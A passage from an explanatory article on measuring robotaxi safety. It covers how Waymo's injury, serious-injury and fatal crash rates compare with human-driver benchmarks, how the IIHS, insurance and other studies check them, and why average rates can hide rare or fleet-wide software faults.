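Human crash rates also vary greatly from place to place. Scanlon and colleagues built separate benchmarks for the counties containing Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles from 2022 crash records and mileage estimates. They removed trucks, buses and motorcycles, because robotaxis are passenger cars, and left out freeways as far as the data allowed. They had to apply each exclusion to both the crash counts and the mileage, since applying it to only one would distort the rate. Leaving out freeways raised the crash rate by 10% in the Phoenix area and by 33% in San Francisco.

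After the correction for unreported crashes, their benchmark for such streets was 1.76 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles nationally, 1.81 in the Phoenix area, 2.26 in Los Angeles and 5.82 in San Francisco. Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 is only 62% below the national benchmark. That is still a large reduction, but the national rate includes small towns and country roads where the cars do not drive. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, extends the benchmarks to freeways, and any assessment of Waymo's freeway driving will need those benchmarks.

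A single rate for a whole county can still mislead if robotaxis spend more time than other cars on its most dangerous streets. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, ask how often human drivers would crash if they divided their miles among neighbourhoods as Waymo's cars do. They calculate the human crash rate in each area, multiply it by the robotaxi miles driven there, add up the results and divide by the total robotaxi miles:

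benchmark = Σ (robotaxi miles in area × human crash rate in area) / total robotaxi miles

Suppose a city has two districts. Human drivers cover 20 million miles downtown, with 160 crashed vehicles, and 80 million in the suburbs, also with 160. Their rate per million miles is 8 downtown, 2 in the suburbs, and 3.2 citywide. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs should be compared with a human rate of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2, or 6.2. If the fleet has 3.1 crashed vehicles per million miles, its rate is half that of human drivers with the same mix of driving, even though it is only slightly below the citywide rate.

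Chen and colleagues divided the three counties into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres and used 21.9 million rider-only miles up to June 2024. The adjustment raised the injury benchmark by 38% in San Francisco, 19% in the Phoenix area and 34% in Los Angeles. These increases favour Waymo, but in Los Angeles the adjustment lowered the benchmark for serious injuries by 1% and for deaths by 7%. Both of those changes were within the margin of error. Early on, it also lowered the benchmark in San Francisco, where Waymo drove most of its first 100,000 miles in the quieter Sunset neighbourhood. The benchmark rose as the service spread to the busier north-east. Without the adjustment, a fleet's record could appear to worsen only because the company had moved into harder districts.

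The table shows roughly how much the reductions in injury crashes depend on the two corrections. The first column gives Waymo's published results through June 2026, and the others give those results recalculated with the factors from Scanlon's and Chen's papers. The last two columns are approximate because Waymo's service areas have grown since Chen's paper.

| City | Published | Without the correction for unreported crashes | Without reweighting | Without either |
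| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco | 90% | 85% | 86% | 80% |
| Phoenix | 71% | 58% | 66% | 50% |
| Los Angeles | 65% | 49% | 53% | 32% |

The last column is too pessimistic, because both corrections account for real differences between the records. But it shows that the size of the claimed benefit depends a good deal on the choice of benchmark in Los Angeles and very little in San Francisco.

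The benchmarks are also out of date, because police data takes months or years to appear. Researchers therefore compare recent robotaxi driving with older human driving. Scanlon and colleagues urge caution about using their 2022 rates for other years. If human drivers now had 10% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark implies, Waymo's reduction would be 80% instead of 82%.

Waymo employees wrote both the benchmark paper and the reweighting paper. Outsiders can repeat much of the work because the human data is public and Waymo publishes its crash list and its mileage, both in total and for each cell, but they still have to trust Waymo's mileage figures.

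### The RAVE checklist

So many choices let an analyst pick the ones that suit a preferred result. *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen recommendations for studies of this kind. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. Its working group included researchers from Waymo, Cruise, IIHS, insurers and several universities.

Researchers should first use compatible measures of crashes and exposure for robotaxis and human drivers. Where a bias remains, they should test how much it affects the result or choose the assumption less favourable to the automated system. They should favour outcomes they can measure directly, and quantify the uncertainty. They should also document their data and each step of the analysis well enough for someone else to repeat it with the same data. They should be careful about using minor crashes to predict severe ones,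 because the two often have different causes.

The checklist does not prescribe particular data or methods, so two studies could follow it and reach different numbers. Waymo says it designed its research to comply, and its researchers have published their own assessment against the checklist. Waymo could present its headline figure of 82% more cautiously. Scanlon and colleagues advised researchers to consider comparing injury crashes with both the corrected and uncorrected human rates, to show the range of possible results, but the 82% figure uses only the corrected rate.

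### Differences that remain

Critics of the comparison point out that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, including dangerous drivers, and that analysts cannot readily calculate a separate rate for sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while impaired. In simulations, the company does use a model of an attentive driver. Waymo's reasoning works for a city deciding whether robotaxis will reduce injuries overall, but a sober, careful driver deciding whether to take one needs a comparison with similar drivers. The average human injury-crash rate is 5.6 times Waymo's, so careful drivers would need a rate 82% below average to match it. If their rate were half the average, Waymo's would still be 64% lower.

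Professional drivers might make a better benchmark for a taxi service. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover compared driverless cars in San Francisco with Uber drivers. They included crashes of all kinds without a common threshold for severity, and they acknowledged that the human drivers had probably reported a smaller share of their crashes. Waymo says no public source yet gives both crashes and mileage for professional drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

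The age of the cars seems to matter less. Waymo's cars are newer than the average American car, and newer cars have better safety features. In a study with Waymo covering 25 million miles, Swiss Re compared the fleet's insurance claims with those for all cars and those for cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than all cars and 90% fewer than the newer cars.

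The mismatch in driving hours probably makes Waymo's record look worse by comparison. In San Francisco, Chen and colleagues found that its cars did 40% of their driving between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24% for human drivers. Most kinds of crash are more frequent during those hours. Matching the hours would raise the human benchmark by 5% for injuries and 16% for airbag deployments, and lower it by 2% for deaths, though the figure for deaths has a wide margin of error. The researchers had to use human traffic data from 2016, had none for the other cities, and could not adjust for time and place together. Weather may favour Waymo slightly, since its cars stop operating in the heaviest fog, rain and blowing sand, while human drivers can continue. Such weather is uncommon in these cities, and nobody has the mileage data to correct for it.

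Empty cars are a more serious problem for the injury figures, because a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt. About half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved an empty robotaxi. Among the more severe crashes from 2021 to 2024, someone was injured in 14% of those with an empty robotaxi, 44% of those with an occupied one, and 66% of human crashes. Jang calculated that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes in how often a crash causes an injury. That percentage can't be applied directly to Waymo's 82% reduction, which is in the rate of injury crashes. If all the robotaxis had been occupied, and injuries had been as common as in the occupied ones, the overall share of driverless crashes with injuries would have risen from 28% to 44%. The same proportional increase in Waymo's injury-crash rate would cut its reduction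 to about 72%. This rough estimate is very uncertain because Jang's figures cover only 167 crashes, some of them from other companies.

Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The similar reduction in airbag deployments is good evidence that the cars avoid severe collisions and don't just carry fewer people who could be hurt. But empty miles also add to the mileage used to calculate the crash rate without transporting anyone. If nearly half of Waymo's miles were empty everywhere, as they are in California, it would have about 1.3 injury crashes for every million miles with a passenger aboard. That is still around 65% below the human benchmark, though the benchmark covers all human driving, including the miles taxi drivers cover between fares.

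### Remote assistance and disengagements

Waymo's cars can request help from remote staff, so some critics argue that they are not truly driving themselves. Waymo replies that this help has always been part of the design. It does not make a comparison of injuries unfair, because Waymo counts a crash whether or not the car had requested help.

Remote assistance does affect what the crash record is evidence for. If a company gave each remote employee many more cars to look after, or began operating where the cars needed help more often, its past crash rate might not hold. The independent audit that Waymo cites checked how the assistance works, not how many crashes it prevents. Remote driving is different because a person controls the car. Jang ran the analysis both with and without the crashes that companies filed under a remote operator, since a person may have been driving some of those cars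 remotely.

Before driverless services existed, people often judged automated cars by their disengagements, the times when a test driver took over. Companies testing in California report their disengagements, but ranking them by miles per disengagement can mislead because the number depends heavily on the route. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) mapped the interventions of a test vehicle on trips to two colleges and found more of them at intersections, at construction sites and in other changing surroundings. The round trips were similar in length, 1.9 and 1.6 kilometres, but the researchers classed 22% of one route and 58% of the other as "dynamic" road. The same software would probably need more interventions on the second route.

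The number of interventions also depends on the test driver. A cautious driver takes over at the first sign of trouble, while another waits to see whether the car will cope. A company could improve its figures by telling drivers to wait longer, which would make the testing more dangerous. A simple count also gives equal weight to the many interventions that prevent nothing worse than an awkward stop and the few that prevent a serious crash. There is no human benchmark for comparison, because nobody takes over from ordinary drivers. Engineers can learn a great deal by studying what would have happened without each intervention, but the raw count does not show whether a car is safer than a human driver, and it cannot be collected when a car runs without a test driver.

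## What the driving records show so far

Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. IIHS researchers, who judged the crash reports themselves, also found that the cars crash less often, but their estimate of the difference in San Francisco was much smaller than Waymo's.

### Waymo's own figures

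Waymo's researchers published two comparisons with human drivers in a peer-reviewed journal, one after 7.1 million rider-only miles and the other after 56.7 million. In the first, Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. In the second, they divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo now updates the comparison on its website using the same methods, and reported 82% fewer injury crashes at both 170 million and 271.3 million miles.

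Waymo had about 183 injury crashes over those 271.3 million miles, which run to June 2026, compared with about 1,024 expected of human drivers at the benchmark rate. The 95% interval for the reduction is 79% to 85%, accounting only for chance. Waymo had about 80 crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, compared with about 437 at the benchmark rate. The table gives Waymo's results by area, with crash counts calculated from its published rates.

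| Area | Rider-only miles | Injury crashes | Airbag crashes | Serious-injury crashes (human drivers, expected) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 71% lower | 77% lower | 1 (10) |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 90% lower | 84% lower | 2 (33) |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 65% lower | 77% lower | 0 (10) |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 84% lower | 90% lower | 0 (3.6) |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 87% lower | 92% lower | 0 (1.9) |
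| All | 271.3 million | 82% lower | 82% lower | 3 (58) |

Waymo's injury-crash rate differs little between areas, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human benchmark varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. San Francisco shows the largest reduction mainly because human drivers there crash so often.

Crash counts can rise even as crashes per mile fall. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 up to early October. But Waymo drove 5 million rider-only miles there in 2024 and 62 million in the following eighteen months. That is about 14 reported crashes per million miles in 2024 and fewer than 7 afterwards. Some of the fall is due to a higher damage threshold for reporting that took effect in 2025,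 so it does not prove that the cars improved. More than 80% of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injuries, and 82 of the 186 happened while the Waymo was stopped.

Waymo has not published a crash rate for the freeway service it ran in five metropolitan areas until California's ban in November 2026. The regulator imposed the ban because the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, according to Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026).

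### Three serious-injury crashes

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that seriously injure or kill someone than human drivers would have over the same distance. Its published rates imply three such crashes, against about 58 for human drivers. Because three is a small count, the size of the reduction is uncertain. A fleet that averaged 8.8 crashes over this distance would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and a fleet that averaged 0.6 would have three or more equally rarely. Compared with 58, those averages are reductions of 85% and 99%, which are the ends of the 95% confidence interval.

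Individual cities have much less data. Atlanta's record shows a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes, but human drivers would have averaged only 1.9 of them over the same distance and would have had none about one time in seven.

The reduction in serious-injury crashes has grown from 92% at 170 million miles to 94% at 220 million and 95% at 271.3 million, but this is weak evidence that the cars are getting better. Figures from Waymo (2026) imply three serious-injury crashes by the end of March 2026, against about 50 expected. By the end of June, the expected number had risen to 58 and the count was still three. At its earlier rate, the fleet would have averaged only half a serious-injury crash over those three months, so zero was the most likely result even if the cars had not improved.

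The count of three may be too low. Waymo includes a crash only if a police report records an incapacitating or fatal injury, and it marks the severity as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. In June 2026 a speeding SUV hit a Waymo that had stopped at a red light in Scottsdale, near Phoenix. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to the federal crash report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Waymo counts one crash in the Phoenix area, probably the one that killed a motorcyclist in Tempe in 2025, so it apparently leaves out the Scottsdale crash.

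*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) also counted two driverless Waymo crashes before 2025 that the company had reported as serious. Scottsdale and the two fatal crashes of 2025 bring the total to at least five. Police may have graded some of the injuries as less severe, in which case Waymo was right to exclude those crashes. Counting all five would lower the estimate from 95% to about 91%, with an interval from 80% to 97%.

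### The IIHS study

The study by Teoh and colleagues at IIHS is the most useful outside check on Waymo's claims. IIHS funded it and released it as a preprint in July 2026. It isn't wholly independent of Waymo, because two of the researchers had worked with Waymo staff on the RAVE checklist, and the study uses Waymo's mileage and the companies' own descriptions of their crashes. But the researchers chose their own human benchmark and decided themselves which crashes to count.

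The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, leaving 977 incidents. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, were not crashes or occurred while a human was driving, along with two that had no usable description. They screened the remaining 736 for crashes worth reporting to the police, and at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each. They marked 80 as "yes" and 79 as "maybe" and counted both groups, which makes the automated cars look worse if some of the "maybe" crashes were too minor to report.

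The federal records note any police involvement, which allows a rough test of these judgements. Police were involved in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of those the researchers rejected. Together, these percentages imply police involvement in about 180 crashes, slightly more than the 159 that Teoh and colleagues kept, although they took the 68% figure as a sign that they had counted too many. If the count of driverless Waymo crashes needed the same upward adjustment, the overall reduction would be about 64% instead of 68%.

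Of the 159 crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymos. The researchers compared them with 901,525 crash involvements among human drivers over 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

| Urban area | Driverless Waymo crashes and miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 31 in 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
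| San Francisco | 25 in 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 in 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 in 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All | 64 in 50.0 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95% interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. This difference did not distort the total, since weighting each area's human rate by Waymo's mileage gives a reduction of 67%.

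Waymo has driven too few miles in Austin to show whether it is safer than human drivers there. Human drivers would have averaged 1.9 crashes over that distance, and Waymo had two. That is compatible with a true crash rate anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate.

The study found an 81% reduction in injury crashes (interval 68% to 89%), close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. Only 14 crashes had a known injury. In another seven, the company had not recorded whether anyone was hurt. If someone was hurt in all seven, the reduction would be about 72%.

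### Why the San Francisco results differ

Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, whereas Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer crashes there. The figures differ partly because the 35% covers crashes of every severity that a person would report. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate was 76% lower in their data, at 0.31 per million miles compared with 1.27 for human drivers. That estimate is based on only five Waymo crashes.

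The choice of human benchmark matters more. During the study period, Waymo drove mostly within San Francisco, but Teoh and colleagues compared it with the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places. They chose this area because official mileage figures were available for it, and said that a county benchmark would have needed more assumptions and time. Scanlon and colleagues found that police recorded 3.98 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles on San Francisco County's surface streets in 2022, about three times the rate for the larger area. Against the county rate, the five injury crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted would be a 92% reduction. Waymo's 90% figure and the IIHS data therefore imply fairly similar injury crash rates for the cars. Their results differ because they use different benchmarks for human driving, and the county rate is the better match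 for a fleet that drove mostly in the city.

Police records probably also miss many minor human crashes in the Bay Area. Injury crashes make up 53% of recorded crashes there, compared with 29% in Phoenix. A higher proportion of Bay Area crashes may really cause injuries, but the records would show the same pattern if police recorded few minor collisions. Arizona's lower damage threshold, $300 compared with California's $1,000, would also widen the gap. If Bay Area records miss more minor crashes, human drivers there look safer than they are, and the 35% figure is too low.

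The human mileage data also has a problem. The official mileage estimate for the Bay Area rose from 8.2 billion in 2023 to 10.5 billion in 2024, possibly because of an error or a change in reporting, which lowered the human crash rate by a quarter. This affects the comparison substantially because Waymo drove 84% of its San Francisco miles in 2024. Applying the 2023 human rate to 2024 would raise the 35% reduction to about 43%. The count of 25 crashes is also subject to chance and is compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 4% to 58%.

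### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide evidence that doesn't depend on police records. In its first study with Waymo, covering 3.8 million miles, Swiss Re found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers and no bodily-injury claims. Its second study covered 25.3 million miles, over which Waymo faced nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims (Jang, 2026, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*). Those claim rates are 88% and 92% lower than for human drivers, which implies that human drivers would have had about 75 property-damage claims and 25 bodily-injury claims over the same distance. Because there were only two bodily-injury claims, the count is consistent with a reduction of roughly 71% to 99% in such claims, allowing for chance alone.

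These are claims by other people against the car's insurance, so they reflect legal responsibility more closely than crash counts do. When someone hits a Waymo at a red light, the crash adds to the company's count but usually doesn't lead to a successful claim against it. This may be why the reduction in bodily-injury claims is larger than the reduction in injury crashes.

Swiss Re supplied the human claims data, but Waymo employees co-authored both studies, so neither study is an independent check. The first has passed peer review, and Waymo says the second is still under review.

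### Which crashes the cars avoid

Waymo's reductions vary greatly by crash type. The next table compares its injury crashes through June 2026 with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The types listed account for 167 of the roughly 183 crashes. A secondary crash results from an earlier collision, as when one car pushes another into a third.

| Type of injury crash | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Difference |
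| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% lower |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% lower |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% lower |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% lower |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% lower |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% lower |
| Secondary | 55 | 23 | 59% lower |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% lower |
| All others | 20 | 3 | 85% lower |

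Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total but would make up only about a sixth of the human total. For the other crash types in the table combined, the reduction is 90%. The difference is probably because a car can avoid driving into others but has less control over who drives into it. Teoh and colleagues found that in two-vehicle rear-end crashes, driverless Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead twice, which is 91% below the human rate. Other vehicles ran into them 13 times, which is 40% below the human rate, but the interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher.

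Some drivers blame the cars for stopping without warning. In Denver in August 2026, a driver hit the car in front and pushed it into a stopped Waymo. According to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, both drivers said the Waymo had stopped suddenly for no reason, while the company said the car was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the rear driver for following too closely. There is no sign in the overall record that other drivers hit Waymos from behind more often than they hit human-driven cars, but the record isn't enough to tell how many rear-end crashes smoother braking would have prevented.

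In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang looked for similar patterns across all the American operators. Jang had no mileage data and could not calculate crash rates, so the study compares the mix of crash types with that in a national sample of human crashes from 2021 to 2024. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of automated cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. Their share was 23% to 46% of the human figure, depending on which crashes Jang counted as serious enough to include. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 19% to 56%. In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, whereas for human drivers the two numbers are equal.

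The finding on turns is the least secure. The language model that classified the crashes matched the companies' structured data on crash type only 74% of the time. When Jang counted every left turn and U-turn in the structured data and adjusted the human sample to match the robotaxis' roads, the difference disappeared. Jang's count includes other kinds of turning crash, so it does not refute the finding, but the finding still depends on the model's classifications.

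Jang's work also gives a reason to distrust the companies' descriptions of crashes. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model correctly classified only seven of these from the written descriptions. Teoh and colleagues used the same kind of description to judge that Waymo's cars were, or might have been, the main contributor in only 10 of their 64 driverless crashes. Human readers may be less misled by a company's wording than the model was, but the 10-in-64 figure still deserves less weight than the crash rate, which does not depend on fault.

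Small samples can also mislead about particular types of crash. The IIHS data includes only three driverless Waymo crashes with cyclists. That rate is 19% above the human rate, but the interval runs from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo's much larger record shows nine injury crashes with cyclists, against 65 expected. This is better evidence that its cars injure fewer cyclists, though it comes from the company.

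### Crashes that killed someone

Driverless Waymos had been in three fatal crashes by early October 2026. All three cars were empty, and none appeared to be at fault:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding vehicle crashed into a line of cars at a traffic light, including a Waymo. The crash killed one person and injured seven, according to NBC Bay Area.
- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian. Less than a second later, another vehicle hit the motorcyclist and drove off, according to Waymo's account in Boing Boing (2025).
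- In Dallas in August 2026, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, as police described in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

The number may have risen since. On 16 November 2026 a speeding car hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix and pushed it into a second Waymo. The speeding car's driver had life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

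Human drivers are also in fatal crashes that other people cause, so an analyst who leaves out the crashes Waymo was not to blame for has to do the same for human drivers. The data for that comparison does not exist, so these accounts do not show that Waymo has reduced deaths to zero.

Even with every crash counted, the numbers are too small to show that Waymo has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would have averaged about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo had two, not counting the Dallas crash, which happened later and outside the areas in its comparison. That is about two-thirds lower, with a confidence interval from 96% lower to 21% higher. The benchmark is also rough, because it comes from whole urban areas and does not include Atlanta. At RAND's national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100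 million miles, the average would be only about three, and human drivers would have had two or fewer more than 40% of the time.

The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes also cannot be used as an estimate of the reduction in deaths. If Waymo's count of three serious-injury crashes includes both fatal crashes, as its definition requires, then two of the three were fatal. For human drivers, the proportion would be about six in 58. The difference may only be bad luck, but it means that most of the measured improvement is in injuries that people survived.

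### Other operators

Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had the largest driverless crash record in the IIHS data after Waymo. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person might have reported to the police, 32 of them in San Francisco and nearly all in 2023. They had no mileage data for Cruise, so they could not calculate a crash rate. At the study's human crash rate, people would have 32 such crashes in about 13 million miles of driving in San Francisco, so Cruise would have had to drive more than that to do better. The researchers judged that Cruise's cars were, or might have been, the main contributor in 22% of its crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo, but with so few crashes this difference could easily be due to chance. Cruise ended driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and NHTSA later announced a consent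 order because the company had not fully reported the crash, which is a reason for caution with any record that a company compiles about itself.

Zoox had 53 crashes in the same data, and the researchers considered 10 of them serious enough to report. All of them happened with a human driver on board, so they aren't evidence about the driverless service Zoox has since opened. Its later crash reports cover driverless cars, but Zoox does not publish those cars' mileage.

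Tesla's published mileage comes from owners supervising the software, not from its driverless taxis. Even if Tesla published the taxis' mileage, their limited hours would complicate a comparison with human drivers. The Los Angeles Times reported that Tesla moved the taxis' closing time in Austin from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. in early October 2026, and that Elon Musk, its chief executive, said they could not run later because the company was still working on how to avoid pets that are hard to see at night. Most kinds of crash are more frequent late at night, so a fair benchmark would have to exclude human driving during the hours when the taxis do not run.

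The American reporting order does not apply in China, so none of these studies cover the fleets that Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide run there. Waymo's results cannot establish how safe those fleets are, because the Chinese companies use different software on different roads.

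## Why a low average crash rate can hide rare and shared failures

Two fleets with the same crash rate can differ greatly in how much they could improve and how badly they could fail. The rate does not show how many faults cause the crashes, or whether one fault could disable hundreds of cars on the same day. It also leaves out dangerous driving that happens not to end in a crash. Despite its low injury-crash rate, Waymo issued at least five recalls for faults in its driving software between December 2025 and November 2026.

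### Many rare kinds of fault

In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, imagined two companies whose fleets each have one unsafe failure per million miles. The first fleet has 100 kinds of fault, each causing a failure once in 100 million miles. The second has 100,000 kinds, each causing a failure once in 100 billion miles. Both companies drive 1 billion test miles and fix every fault they see.

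| | First fleet | Second fleet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kinds of fault at the start | 100 | 100,000 |
| Failures in 1 billion miles | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Times each kind occurs, on average | 10 | 0.01 |
| Kinds the engineers see and fix | almost certainly all 100 | about 1,000 |
| Miles per failure afterwards | no failures left, most likely | 1.01 million |

The first company has probably solved its problem. The second has done just as much driving and repair work, but about 99,000 kinds of fault remain and its cars fail almost as often as before. It would need to drive nearly 70 billion miles to halve its failure rate this way, which would take about 360 years at Waymo's recent pace.

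In statistical terms, the second fleet's failures have a heavy tail, meaning that very many kinds of rare event together make up much of the risk. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail" in 2018, and no robotaxi company has published the data needed to tell whether real driving has one. He was more confident in a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, partly because ordinary things can combine in so many ways. For example, a car may see a stop sign, a pole and a person. If the person is leaning on a fixed pole, the car should stop and then go, but if the person is a construction worker holding up the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it round. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown hazards may cost more than any company could afford.

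Koopman's two-fleet example assumes that each repair removes only one kind of fault, but real improvements can remove many. A car that slows down whenever it cannot interpret a scene may avoid thousands of failures that its engineers have never seen. Koopman argues that companies already depend on a general remedy of this sort, in which the car requests help from a remote employee. This works only if the car detects that it needs help, and if the employee understands the scene, has enough time and control to act, and makes the right decision. The example is therefore a good argument against relying on fixing faults one by one, but it does not show that robotaxis cannot become much safer.

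### The chance that the next failure is new

The two fleets have the same failure rate, but an engineer could tell them apart by listing the causes of their failures. In the first list the same faults keep recurring, while in the second nearly every failure is new. The statistician I. J. Good turned this difference into an estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If a fleet has had n failures, and s kinds of failure have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next failure will be of an unseen kind is about

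s / n

To see why, we can remove one failure from the list at random and treat it as the next one to happen. Its kind is missing from the rest of the list only if that kind occurred exactly once. This is true of s of the n failures, so the chance of picking one of them is s/n.

Suppose a company has investigated 40 failures. Three faults caused 12, 6 and 4 of them, four others caused two each, and ten faults caused one each. The estimated share of future failures that would come from faults not yet seen is the number of faults seen only once divided by the number of failures, which is 10/40, or 25%. Fixing all 17 known faults perfectly should therefore reduce the failure rate by about three-quarters. The estimate would be close to zero for Koopman's first fleet and about 99% for his second.

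Ecologists use this method to estimate the chance of finding a new species, and *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought it into software testing. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes using it to decide when to release software. s/n is conservative only on average, though the paper describes it as a conservative upper bound because a fault seen once may be a fairly common one that happened to occur only once. In the paper's simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29% and the true figure 28%, but a company that treated s/n as a safe limit would have underestimated its risk in 47% of trials.

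The problem gets worse if a developer keeps testing until the estimate looks good enough. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derived an upper limit on the chance that the next test reveals a new kind of failure. The limit remains valid however often the developer checks it. Because it is a limit on the chance per test, it counts all tests, including those without failures. The basic method assumes that the tests are a random sample of the system's intended use, but they extend it to tests that differ from that use in a known way.

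The analyst also has to decide which failures are of the same kind. In June 2026 Waymo recalled its cars for driving into freeway construction zones, and in November it recalled them for driving in closed freeway lanes. Counting these as two kinds of failure rather than one could raise the estimated chance of new kinds. The method needs a record of every occurrence, because a list with one entry per kind would make every failure look new. Companies do not publish such records, so outsiders cannot make the estimate for any robotaxi fleet.

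### The Tempe and San Francisco crashes

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the software detected her more than five seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed the software to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The employee at the wheel, who should have intervened, had been looking at a phone.

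Uber had said three months earlier that its cars had driven 2 million automated miles. Human drivers would average only about 0.02 deaths over that distance, so the lack of deaths was no evidence that the cars were safe. Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes in automated mode since September 2016, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber. Little could be learned from those crashes about how the software handled pedestrians. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, by Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, analysed California's public test record, which covered only 1.1 million miles from 2014 to 2017 and did not include Uber's driving in Arizona.

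Test drivers supervised these miles, and a driver can keep a software fault out of the crash record until the day he or she misses it. Koopman argued that companies should expect a pedestrian in the road, a failure of immature software and a lapse by a lone test driver. He thought the lesson of Tempe was that companies had to make sure the driver stayed alert.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car operating without a human supervisor. The Cruise car braked but still hit her. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. Few human drivers would pull over after hitting someone without first checking where the person was.

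Cruise claimed that its cars had fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles. Even if that was correct, it gave little warning of rare, serious crashes. When Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles without a fix. Its driverless cars had covered about 5 million miles. At those rates, a fleet would have a 61% to 95% chance of driving that far without such a crash.

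### When many cars fail together

Human drivers make mistakes largely independently, but every car with the same software has the same faults. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes many copies of a system fail together. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out that such failures are neither random nor independent, which undermines the usual calculation of a confidence interval.

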